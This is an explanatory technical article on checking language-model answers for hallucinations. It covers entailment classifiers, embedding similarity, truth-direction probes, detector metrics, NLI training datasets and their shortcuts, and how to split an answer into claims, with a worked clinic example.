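# Detecting hallucinated or contradicted content in generated answers with sentence entailment and embedding direction

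## What is checked, and against what

Hallucination is fluent text from a language model that is false or has no basis in the material the model had to work from. A language model writes by picking one likely word fragment after another, and its false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. Checking a sentence therefore requires comparing it with a *reference*, such as a retrieved document, the article the model had to summarise or a known correct answer. Two kinds of program can make this comparison without a human reader. An *entailment classifier* takes in the reference and a sentence of the answer and estimates whether the reference supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. A *sentence encoder* turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and a short formula then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

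The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) note that the word once had a positive sense in computer vision, where it meant filling in missing detail in an image. In work on text, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* by Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), it first meant a machine translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any part of a summary that the article did not support. When models began to answer questions without being given an article, the word came to cover factual errors as well.

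### Faithfulness and factuality

Because of that history, one word covers two properties: *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the supplied reference, and *factuality*, which is truth about the world. They usually occur together because references are usually right, but an answer can have either one without the other.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of machine-written summaries with expert annotations, includes the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. A summary that repeats the statement is faithful but false. Correcting it to "water is odorless" makes the summary true, but the correction counts as a hallucination by the standard of faithfulness.

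A sentence can also be true when the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article does not state or imply the year of the election, but one system's summary correctly gave it as 2016.

A sentence with no basis in the reference can still be true, but with the summarization systems of 2020 such additions were usually false. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by the journalists themselves. Depending on the system, 73 to 79 percent of the summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated. The figure for the journalists' summaries was 77 percent, presumably because the journalists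 knew things that the article left out. Over 90 percent of the material that the systems added from outside the article was wrong.

Newer models know more, and their harmless additions have become harder to ignore. Bao and colleagues therefore gave their annotators a label for "benign" hallucinations, which the passage does not support but world knowledge or common sense does, and another for cases that readers might dispute. Changing only the definition of hallucination raised the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, from 49 percent when only clear and unwelcome cases counted to 84 percent when disputed and benign ones counted too. The passages were deliberately chosen to be hard, because existing detectors disagreed on them, so neither rate represents ordinary use.

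Researchers sometimes disagree about which reference should take precedence. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify what it takes as true, how much of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. A classifier or encoder can't make these choices, because it only compares an answer with the text it is given. If that text is wrong, even a perfect faithfulness detector will pass a false answer that agrees with it.

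### Three verdicts

A generated sentence is *supported* if the reference implies it, *contradicted* if the reference rules it out, and *unsupported* if the reference does neither. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks define hallucination, makes the same three-way distinction but calls the last case "undetermined".

In the invented example used throughout, the reference is "The clinic opened in 2015 and treats about 300 patients a week", and a model has written four sentences about the clinic.

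| Generated sentence | Verdict | Label in natural language inference | Usual older name |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has been open since 2015 | supported | entailment | not hallucinated |
| It opened in 2005 | contradicted | contradiction | intrinsic hallucination |
| It did not open in 2015 | contradicted | contradiction | intrinsic hallucination |
| Treatment is free | unsupported | neutral | extrinsic hallucination |

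The verdicts in the table are based on an ordinary reading, in which both texts describe the same clinic and the same opening. Under strict logic, the clinic could also have closed for a year in between or opened twice. "Treatment is free" may well be true, but it can't be checked against the reference.

The third column concerns *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the *premise*, entails another, the *hypothesis*, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Here the reference is the premise and the generated sentence is the hypothesis. The order matters because entailment can hold in one direction only. The full reference entails that the clinic opened in 2015, but the opening date alone does not entail the figure of 300 patients a week.

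The fourth column follows Ji and colleagues, who call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the source and *extrinsic* if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In one of their examples, the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved in the United States. Changing the year to 2021 in a summary is an intrinsic hallucination, while adding that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic one, because the source does not mention China. In *NLI to the Rescue*, Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya run an NLI classifier on the article and summary, and treat "contradiction" as intrinsic and "neutral" as extrinsic.

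The fit is looser than it appears in the table. Maynez and colleagues, whose annotations Badathala and colleagues built on, sorted hallucinations by where the material came from. Their intrinsic cases misuse names or facts from the article, whether or not the article contradicts the resulting claim. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions Khan as a likely rival but does not confirm that he had ever been mayor, so Maynez and colleagues labelled the phrase intrinsic. Under the three verdicts the phrase is unsupported, but a classifier that reasonably answered "neutral" would be marked wrong under the mapping.

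The meanings of these terms have since shifted further. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with the model's *training data*. After the 2024 Paris Games, a model trained on data up to September 2023 might still name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. Its answer would be out of date but not a hallucination under this definition, because it agrees with the training data. The paper's "intrinsic" category also covers content that the input neither supports nor contradicts, which could include "Treatment is free". The three verdicts avoid these shifts in meaning because they describe only the relation between two texts.

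Definitions differ on whether an unsupported sentence counts as a hallucination. Ji and colleagues count it. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, an answer contains a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false by the chosen reference, so a claim of unknown status is not enough. A checker that reports all three verdicts can be used with either definition, but one that reports only "fine" or "hallucinated" is tied to one of them.

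### Two instruments

An entailment classifier receives premise and hypothesis as one input, with a marker between them. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, call a network used in this way a cross-encoder, and point out that it can compare the two sentences directly, even word by word. With "It opened in 2005", the network can set "2005" beside "2015" before it reaches any decision. The output is three probabilities that add up to one: perhaps 0.02 for entailment, 0.95 for contradiction and 0.03 for neutral. (These numbers are invented. Real classifiers learn the task from large sets of sentence pairs that people have labelled.)

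A sentence encoder processes each text separately and returns one vector, the text's *embedding*. The comparison uses only these vectors, so it misses anything the encoder left out of the reference's vector, even if the generated sentence depends on it. Embeddings are much faster to compare than pairs of texts. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, a cross-encoder must process 49,995,000 pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych put at about 65 hours on 2019 hardware. Encoding the 10,000 sentences once took about 5 seconds, and comparing the vectors took about a hundredth of a second more. This makes embeddings the clear choice for searching a large collection, but speed matters much less when checking one answer against one reference, which involves only a few pairs.

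The usual comparison is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling u to (6, 8) doesn't change the cosine, because the length cancels out. The vector (−4, 3) is at right angles to u, so their cosine is 0, while (−3, −4) points the opposite way from u and gives −1. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of coordinates.

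The cosine between two sentence embeddings measures how similar the sentences are, so values of 1, 0 and −1 do not correspond to agreement, unrelatedness and contradiction. Contradictory sentences share their topic and most of their words, so their embeddings tend to lie close together. Even unrelated texts get a clearly positive cosine, because encoders place their vectors in a narrow region. How positive depends on the encoder. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six common encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with one encoder and 0.189 with another. A cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5 percent of the test pairs with one encoder and 84.5 percent with another. The encoders did rank the pairs in nearly the right order of similarity.

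Some methods use a different direction, from the embedding of a question to the embedding of its answer. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a detector that takes the cosine between a new answer's *displacement direction* and the average displacement of answers known to be well grounded. Computing an answer's displacement requires only the question, the answer and an encoder, which can be unrelated to the model that wrote the answer.

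The literature on "truth directions" instead examines a language model's hidden states, the long vectors that each layer produces as the model processes text. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to separate true statements from false ones using the hidden states of one layer. The probe's weights form a vector, which is the truth direction for that layer. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such sentences from the fourth layer of a Llama model, but up to the tenth layer they systematically labelled true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found that a single direction captures only part of the information in the hidden states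 about whether a model's own answer is correct.

A probe of this kind needs access to the generating model's internals, but it needs no reference text when it runs. It estimates something closer to factuality than to faithfulness. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) class such methods as "white-box" in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors, and note that they suit open models better than models that outsiders can only query over the internet.

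### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each answer a score, and Li and colleagues use higher scores for a higher risk of hallucination. Below are ten example answers, made up for illustration, in order of score. Four of them are hallucinated.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
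| Hallucinated? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

The detector flags every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.55, it flags A, B, C and D. *Recall*, also called coverage, is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, here three of four, or 75 percent. The *false positive rate* is the share of faithful answers that it wrongly flags, here one of six, or 17 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches G as well and raises recall to 100 percent, but E and F join C as false alarms, and the false positive rate rises to 50 percent. Either number alone can mislead, since a detector that flags every answer has perfect recall but also flags every faithful answer.

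*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. The table has four hallucinated answers and six faithful ones, which make 24 pairs. A and B each outscore all six faithful answers, D outscores five and G outscores three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A user who must accept or reject an answer still needs a threshold, which even a high AUROC does not supply.

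All three measures depend on the "yes" and "no" labels in the bottom row, and so on the definition used to assign them. For this reason, Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, and that headline figures from different benchmarks are often not comparable. Suppose that B, one of the ten answers, has only one fault, an unsupported but true sentence like "Treatment is free", and that the benchmark allows such sentences. The detector's scores stay the same, but at the 0.55 threshold recall falls from 75 to 67 percent and the false positive rate rises from 17 to 29 percent. AUROC, which covers all thresholds, drops from 0.83 to 0.71.

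## How an entailment classifier judges one sentence

Most entailment classifiers use a design from *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced Google's network of the same name. As an example, the steps below use the false sentence "It opened in 2005" and its reference, "The clinic opened in 2015 and treats about 300 patients a week".

### From two texts to three probabilities

A program called a tokeniser cuts both texts into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and puts them in a single row: a start marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and another separator. If every word here is one token, the row has 12 tokens of premise, 4 of hypothesis and 3 markers, 19 in all. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that BERT computes a vector for each token by adding three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position in the row and one for the text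 it belongs to. Without the last two, "opened" in the premise and "opened" in the hypothesis would start with the same vector.

The network then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which update them by *attention*. Each layer contains several units called attention heads. For every token i, a head computes a weight α_ij for each token j in the row. The weights for one token add up to one, and the head's output for that token is a weighted sum:

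o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Here v_j is a vector that the head derives from token j. The version of BERT examined in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head computes 19 × 19 = 361 weights for this row. Any word can draw on any other word, on either side of the separator. *Explicit Pairwise Word Interaction Modeling Improves Pretrained Transformers* (2019) identifies this as the key point of the design. The vector for "2005" can therefore take in information from "2015", and the vector for "It" from "clinic".

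After the last layer, a small output layer turns the start marker's vector into three numbers called *logits*, one for each label. (The BERT model in *Multi-Perspective Inferrer* (2019) uses the average of all the token vectors instead.) Logits can have any size and either sign. The *softmax* function converts them into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_N) + exp(z_C))

where z_E, z_N and z_C are the logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and k is any one of the three labels. Suppose the logits for "It opened in 2005" are −1.5, −1.1 and 2.4. Their exponentials are 0.223, 0.333 and 11.023, which add up to 11.579. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.02 for entailment, 0.03 for neutral and 0.95 for contradiction. (The logits are invented, like all the classifier outputs for the clinic sentences in this section.)

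During training, the network processes pairs that people have labelled, and the penalty for each is −ln P(correct label). For this pair, the penalty is only 0.05 if the annotators labelled it a contradiction, but 3.95 if they labelled it an entailment, in which case training shifts the network's weights much further. The procedure contains no rules of logic, so what the classifier labels as entailment depends entirely on what the annotators meant by the term.

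### Who labelled the training data

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave photo captions, without the photos, to about 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. For each caption, the workers wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They were told to use only the original caption "and what you know about the world". For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch", respectively. The resulting dataset, SNLI, contains 570,152 pairs of original and new captions.

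SNLI is narrow because captions describe simple visible scenes. For *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) had 387 annotators do nearly the same task with sentences from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 sentence pairs.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built the fact-checking dataset FEVER more cautiously. They trained 50 annotators, who wrote and altered claims based on Wikipedia sentences and then searched Wikipedia for evidence on each of the 185,445 claims. A claim counted as supported if the selected sentences alone gave "strong reason to believe" it. Annotators were not supposed to use their own knowledge. If the evidence said that Shakira is a Colombian singer, they were to label "Shakira is Canadian" as lacking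 enough information, because a person can hold two citizenships. SNLI workers were encouraged to use their knowledge of the world, so they could reasonably have labeled the same pair a contradiction.

FEVER's claims with too little information to verify or refute them also had no evidence attached. To train a classifier on these claims, Thorne and colleagues paired each with a random Wikipedia sentence or with one from the most closely matching page. A classifier could learn from the random pairs that "neutral" means "off topic". That would make it less useful for detecting hallucinations, because an unsupported sentence such as "Treatment is free" usually comes with a reference on the same topic.

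Two later collections target the weaknesses of classifiers trained on the earlier ones. To build one of them, ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019) gave workers a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a current classifier would misclassify. The workers kept trying until they succeeded or ran out of attempts, and other people then checked the successful examples. After each of three rounds, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger classifier on the new material. The three rounds produced about 163,000 training pairs.

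Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, started from Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. One edit raised the reported sales of the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports the claim that Prius sold less than 5 million units, and the new one refutes it. Seventy native English speakers wrote such claims. The resulting dataset, VitaminC, also includes examples in which annotators rewrote FEVER's evidence, and has about 489,000 claim-evidence pairs in total.

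Current checkers usually combine several of these sources. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents HallDetect, a system that uses a 435-million-parameter classifier whose training data include MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI. The classifier's three labels therefore reflect the judgements of people who followed different instructions.

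### Looser than logic, and one-way

In logic, a premise entails a conclusion only if the conclusion cannot be false while the premise is true. NLI labels follow a looser standard. Under the most widely cited definition, which Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) discuss in *Defining Textual Entailment*, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the text would infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. Their examples show how far this departs from logic. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" only for readers who know where Paris is. "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" entails that some died, because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have said so. It doesn't logically entail this, since "most survived" is also true if all of them did.

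Korman and colleagues prefer to ask what a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring. On their account too, adding text can remove an entailment. If the crash report continues "In fact, everyone did", nobody would still infer that some passengers died. A checker given only the first sentence of the report could pass a claim that the full report rules out.

The two standards also differ on quotations. The Stanford NLP Group's *Explanation of Sentence Classification* separates strictly entailed hypotheses from merely implied ones, and puts many hypotheses drawn from quotes in the second group because people can say things that aren't true. If a reference reports that the director *said* the clinic opened in 2015, and the answer states the date as fact, a classifier may well return "entailment".

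Contradiction also depends on a convention that both sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues point out that a report of a boat sinking in the Pacific conflicts with a report of one sinking in the Atlantic only if both are about the same sinking. For this reason, they had SNLI's writers describe a single scene. But they also show that applying the assumption to every pair of sentences gives absurd results, since "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would then contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today". The assumption is harmless in the clinic example, because "It" plainly refers to the clinic. It is riskier when an answer mentions a second clinic that opened in 2005, because a classifier may treat 2005 as a wrong date for the first clinic.

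Entailment is directional, so swapping the two texts can change the label. The reference entails "It has been open since 2015", but that sentence does not entail the reference because it contains nothing about patients, so the correct label after a swap is neutral. "It opened in 2005" contradicts the reference in both orders because the two statements cannot both be true. "Treatment is free" is neutral in both orders.

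Giving the classifier the texts in the wrong order can cause serious errors. Suppose an answer reads "The clinic opened in 2015, treats about 300 patients a week and charges nothing", but the reference gives only the first two facts. In the correct order, the reference is the premise, and the label is neutral because the reference does not mention charges. In the wrong order, the answer is the premise, and it entails everything in the reference, so the checker would approve the invented detail. It would also flag short, accurate answers for leaving things out.

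### Four scores from one output

A checker has to turn the classifier's three probabilities into a decision. The table gives invented probabilities for the four clinic sentences and two scores computed from them. The entailment probability or the contradiction probability can also be used as a score on its own.

| Generated sentence | P(entailment) | P(neutral) | P(contradiction) | 1 − P(entailment) | P(entailment) − P(contradiction) |
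|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has been open since 2015 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| It opened in 2005 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.93 |
| It did not open in 2015 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.99 | −0.96 |
| Treatment is free | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.97 | −0.02 |

A rule that flags sentences with P(contradiction) above 0.5 catches both wrong statements about the opening. It does not flag "Treatment is free", which scores 0.05, close to the supported sentence's 0.01. This is fine if hallucination means only content that contradicts the reference. If it also includes unsupported content, the rule misses those errors, and no reasonable threshold will fix that.

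Flagging sentences with 1 − P(entailment) above 0.5 catches all three faulty sentences. But their scores are 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, so the rule can't separate an invented addition from a wrong date. This is because 1 − P(entailment) equals P(neutral) + P(contradiction), and the sum doesn't show which of the two was large. P(entailment) carries the same information on a reversed scale. Flagging sentences with P(entailment) below 0.5 therefore selects the same sentences, and both scores give the same AUROC once higher values stand for higher risk.

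The difference P(entailment) − P(contradiction) ranges from −1 to 1, with supported sentences near the top, contradicted ones near the bottom and unsupported ones around zero. HallDetect computes this score for each claim, using the highest value of each probability across the source's passages. In an illustrative example by Oukelmoun and colleagues, the source is a news story about a light-rail extension. A claim that the mayor opposed the project contradicts the story and scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. A claim that the new stations will have underground parking, which the story never mentions, scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15.

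But a value near zero is ambiguous. Probabilities of 0.48 for entailment, 0.48 for contradiction and 0.04 for neutral also give zero, although they indicate strong signs of both support and conflict. A cut-off at exactly zero is also sensitive to small changes. "Treatment is free" falls just below it at −0.02, and swapping its two small probabilities would put it just above.

Another option is to keep all three probabilities and report the most probable label, as Badathala and colleagues do. This rule gives the right verdict on all four clinic sentences, but it can be too lenient in close cases. For example, a sentence with 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction would count as supported, even though the other two labels have a combined probability of 0.60.

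### Shortcuts

None of these rules helps when the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Much of the research on such errors dates from 2018 to 2021, when classifiers began to match human performance on SNLI and researchers studied how.

Hypotheses that repeat the premise's words are often entailed, so a classifier can do well by treating word overlap as support. HANS, a test set that McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, contains pairs on which this shortcut fails. In a pair of the same style, the premise "The clinic near the hospital opened in 2015" contains every word of the hypothesis "The hospital opened in 2015", in the same order, but does not entail it. Classifiers trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on such pairs.

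The Wikipedia edits in VitaminC test something similar, because the old and new sentences share nearly all their words. Schuster and colleagues took claims from FEVER and replaced the evidence with a near-copy that reversed the correct verdict. A classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56 percent of cases. Adding VitaminC to its training data raised this to 86 percent, and a larger classifier with the same training reached 91 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy on FEVER.

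A cruder test lowers the overlap by adding "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. Nie and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, labeled about 91 percent of ordinary MultiNLI pairs correctly but only about 67 percent of pairs with the added phrase. Training on ANLI did not change the second figure.

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues independently showed that a classifier could often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. This is possible because people who have to write a false sentence quickly tend to use certain words, such as "not". Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with RoBERTa, training one version on premises and hypotheses and another on hypotheses only. Random guessing would be correct about 33 percent of the time.

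| Test set | Accuracy with both texts | Accuracy with the hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.6% | 71.4% |
| MultiNLI (familiar genres) | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 73.8% | 49.7% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 44.4% | 42.8% |

A hallucination detector that works this way would judge an answer by its wording and ignore the reference. It might flag "It did not open in 2015" because of the "not", and would then also flag "It did not open in 2005", which the reference supports. The last two rows of the table have a different explanation. Those pairs were so hard that RoBERTa did almost no better with the premise than without it. VitaminC counters the shortcut by pairing the same claim with evidence for it and evidence against it, so that the claim alone does not reveal the correct label.

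### Numbers, dates and outside knowledge

"It opened in 2005" differs from a correct sentence by one digit. Such errors were hard for early classifiers. Nie and colleagues report that an older system scored 28.8 percent on a test of numerical reasoning. RoBERTa scored 62.1 percent when trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, and 80.6 percent once they added ANLI. Schuster and colleagues saw a similar gain on real Wikipedia edits, which often change a quantity. Their larger classifier got 49 percent right after training on MultiNLI, 59 percent after FEVER, and 89 percent after both FEVER and VitaminC.

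Language models that check claims have since shown the same problem. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) altered the numbers in true claims to make them false, and supplied the correct evidence. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was first trained only on unaltered claims. It labelled 96 percent of the original true claims correctly, but only 9 percent of the altered ones as false. Adding altered claims to its training data raised the latter figure to as much as 98.7 percent. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 Pro scored 74 percent without special training.

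Results varied widely around that last average. GPT-5.4 Pro caught 90 percent of claims in which a random number of the same length replaced the true one, the kind of error in "It opened in 2005". It caught only 17 percent of claims in which "#" signs replaced the digits. Aarnes and Setty count those as false, but a claim with its number blanked out is arguably unsupported, so the 74 percent somewhat understates how well the model handles wrong numbers. Qwen3-8B caught 63 percent of the altered claims before any special training, so training on unaltered claims alone made it much worse. Adding claims with random replacement numbers, but no other alterations, to its training data raised its score to 81 percent across all kinds of alteration. An entailment classifier may likewise need wrong numbers among its training examples.

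Judging some sentences requires facts that neither text contains. To infer "The clinic treats more than 10,000 patients a year" from 300 patients a week, a reader must know that a year has 52 weeks and multiply to get about 15,600 visits, assuming one visit per patient each week. A careful reader might still object that the same people may come back. Nie and colleagues had 1,500 ANLI examples that had fooled a model analysed, and 58 percent needed outside facts or further reasoning.

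Relying too much on outside knowledge is also a risk, because a faithfulness checker has to judge sentences by the reference even where the reference is wrong. Schuster and colleagues included fictional evidence in VitaminC partly for this reason. Their classifier has to accept the claim that a president honoured Tom Hanks when the evidence supports it, and reject the same claim when an invented version of the evidence contradicts it.

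### When the annotators disagree

Part of the classifier's error has no technical fix, because people do not always agree on the right label. Bowman and colleagues had four workers besides the original writer label about a tenth of SNLI's pairs. All five labels matched for 58.3 percent of these pairs, and no label was chosen by three or more people for 2 percent. MultiNLI's figures are almost the same, at 58.2 and 1.8 percent. In SNLI, the majority chose a different label from the writer's in 6.8 percent of cases. Most training pairs have only the writer's label, so a majority would probably disagree with a similar share of them.

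People agreed least on the neutral label, which marks unsupported sentences and is where hallucination detection most needs agreement. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. For example, given the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The official label is neutral, so a classifier that gives any other answer counts as wrong.

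FEVER's trained annotators agreed no better overall than SNLI's. When five of them labelled the same 7,506 claims, their kappa was 0.68, against 0.70 for SNLI, although they also had to find the evidence themselves. Thorne and colleagues regard this as encouraging for such a complex task. For a checker, it means that careful readers would also disagree about some sentences near the threshold, and a single "supported" or "unsupported" label hides that disagreement.

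## From single sentences to a whole answer

Most answers contain several sentences, and one sentence can contain several facts. To check a whole answer, a program splits it into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and finds the passages of the reference that are relevant to it. An entailment classifier then scores each claim, and a formula combines the scores into one verdict. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong verdict, even if the classifier makes none.

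### Claims that make sense alone

Suppose the question is "When did the clinic open?" and the model answers "2015". A bare number is neither true nor false, so no reference can entail it. The checker must first join the question and answer into "The clinic opened in 2015". *CoverBench* (2024), a benchmark for verifying complex claims, uses a language model for this. In the prompt's example, the answer "741,000,000" to a question about Europe's population, to the nearest million, becomes "The population of Europe, rounded to the nearest million, is 741,000,000".

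Some checkers skip this step. In *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2023) used bare answers as hypotheses and ignored the questions, accepting that an answer could then count as grounded even if it was wrong or irrelevant. If a model replied "300" to the question about the clinic's opening, such a checker might pass the answer because the reference mentions 300 patients, even though the reference doesn't support the full sentence "The clinic opened in the year 300".

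Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, trained a language model to combine a question and its answer into a full sentence, and compared this with putting the answer after the question. Full sentences helped an entailment classifier pick out correct answers on all the question sets they tried. The conversion can go wrong. Given "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the answer "Mike Pence", their converter wrote that Mike Pence is the vice president. A reference from that time could entail this sentence, even though the sentence gives no age. But such failures were rare. Of the 300 system errors they examined by hand, they traced 18 to the rewriting of questions or passages and 135 to plain mistakes by the classifier.

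Pronouns cause a similar problem. For example, a reference might read "The clinic opened in 2015. The hospital next door opened in 2005", and an answer might read "There is a hospital next door. It opened in 2005". The answer is faithful, but when "It opened in 2005" is separated from the sentence before it, the classifier may label it as supported by the hospital sentence and contradicted by the clinic sentence. Replacing "It" with "The hospital" removes the false contradiction.

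Oukelmoun and colleagues identify lost pronoun references as the main bottleneck in HallDetect. Their prompt tells a language model to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it looks wrong, because correcting an error would hide the hallucination from the classifier. The prompt also requires standalone sentences, which conflicts with exact copying when a claim begins with a pronoun such as "It".

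Sentences from the reference need the same treatment if the classifier receives them alone. In one case, Chen, Choi and Durrett's system failed to replace "The work" with "The Art of War" in a sentence about Sun Tzu, and the classifier then rejected the correct claim that he wrote *The Art of War*.

### How finely to split

If a checker doesn't split "The clinic opened in 2015 and charges nothing" into two claims, it can accept the whole sentence because the first half is correct, even though the second half is invented. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this among its system's recurring errors, with the verifier accepting undivided claims when the evidence supported only part of them.

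Splitting claims too finely loses meaning. "According to its director, the clinic may have opened in 2015" can become "The clinic opened in 2015", which is a much stronger claim. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of claim splitting for fact-checking, found that a widely used general method often splits too far and weakens such qualifiers. In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), forcing every claim into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) lowered accuracy by as much as 27.6 percentage points compared with checking the claim directly, because short claims broke into fragments too vague to verify. A method that produced only as many facts as the claim contained lowered accuracy by at most 7.4 points. The paper also tested a remedy, which is to check each fact a second time with the full claim as context.

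Splitting claims helps most when they are complicated. In *CREDENCE*, it raised accuracy by 25.8 points on scientific claims but by only 0.2 points on FEVER, whose claims are already simple. These figures come from a majority vote over the pieces, which suits fact-checking better than hallucination detection because an answer with two supported claims and one invented claim would pass.

A stricter rule requires support for every piece. *DecMetrics* (2025) used this rule and reports slightly worse fact-checking with splitting than without it. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that splitting also produces minor claims that are hard to verify, and failing to verify one of them is enough to reject a sound statement.

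Lei and colleagues avoid some of these losses by keeping sentences whole. Their system first drops sentences without factual content, such as "I hope this helps", which no reference would entail. A language model then labels each remaining sentence, and a neutral label counts as hallucinated. The model rechecks each sentence that passes, once for every name, date or similar item in it, with that item marked in the full sentence. The team added this second round because the language models tended to overlook details in sentences that contained many.

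### Choosing the evidence

Long references don't fit into most entailment classifiers, so a checker has to choose which part to use as the premise. Embeddings are well suited to this. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes a typical pipeline that picks the passage most similar to each claim, runs an entailment classifier on the pair, and averages the entailment probabilities over all claims.

Contradictory sentences tend to have similar embeddings, which helps here because the search should find the passage about the clinic's opening whether it confirms or refutes the claimed year. The slower classifier then runs on only a few pairs.

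If the search returns the wrong passage, the classifier can label the pair it receives correctly and still give the wrong verdict on the claim. A supported claim comes out as neutral because its evidence is elsewhere. A contradicted claim may too, and a rule that flags only contradictions will then miss it. In 31 of Chen, Choi and Durrett's 300 errors, the deciding information was in another part of the document. For example, a sentence introducing Roxette as a Swedish pop duo did not mention the song "It Must Have Been Love", which appeared only later in the text.

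In another 67 cases, the answer was right but the passage did not support it. One claim was that John von Neumann developed the central processing unit, but the passage said only that he had distributed a paper about an early computer. The classifier was correct to reject the claim as unsupported by that passage, but the benchmark counted the rejection as an error because the answer matched the official one.

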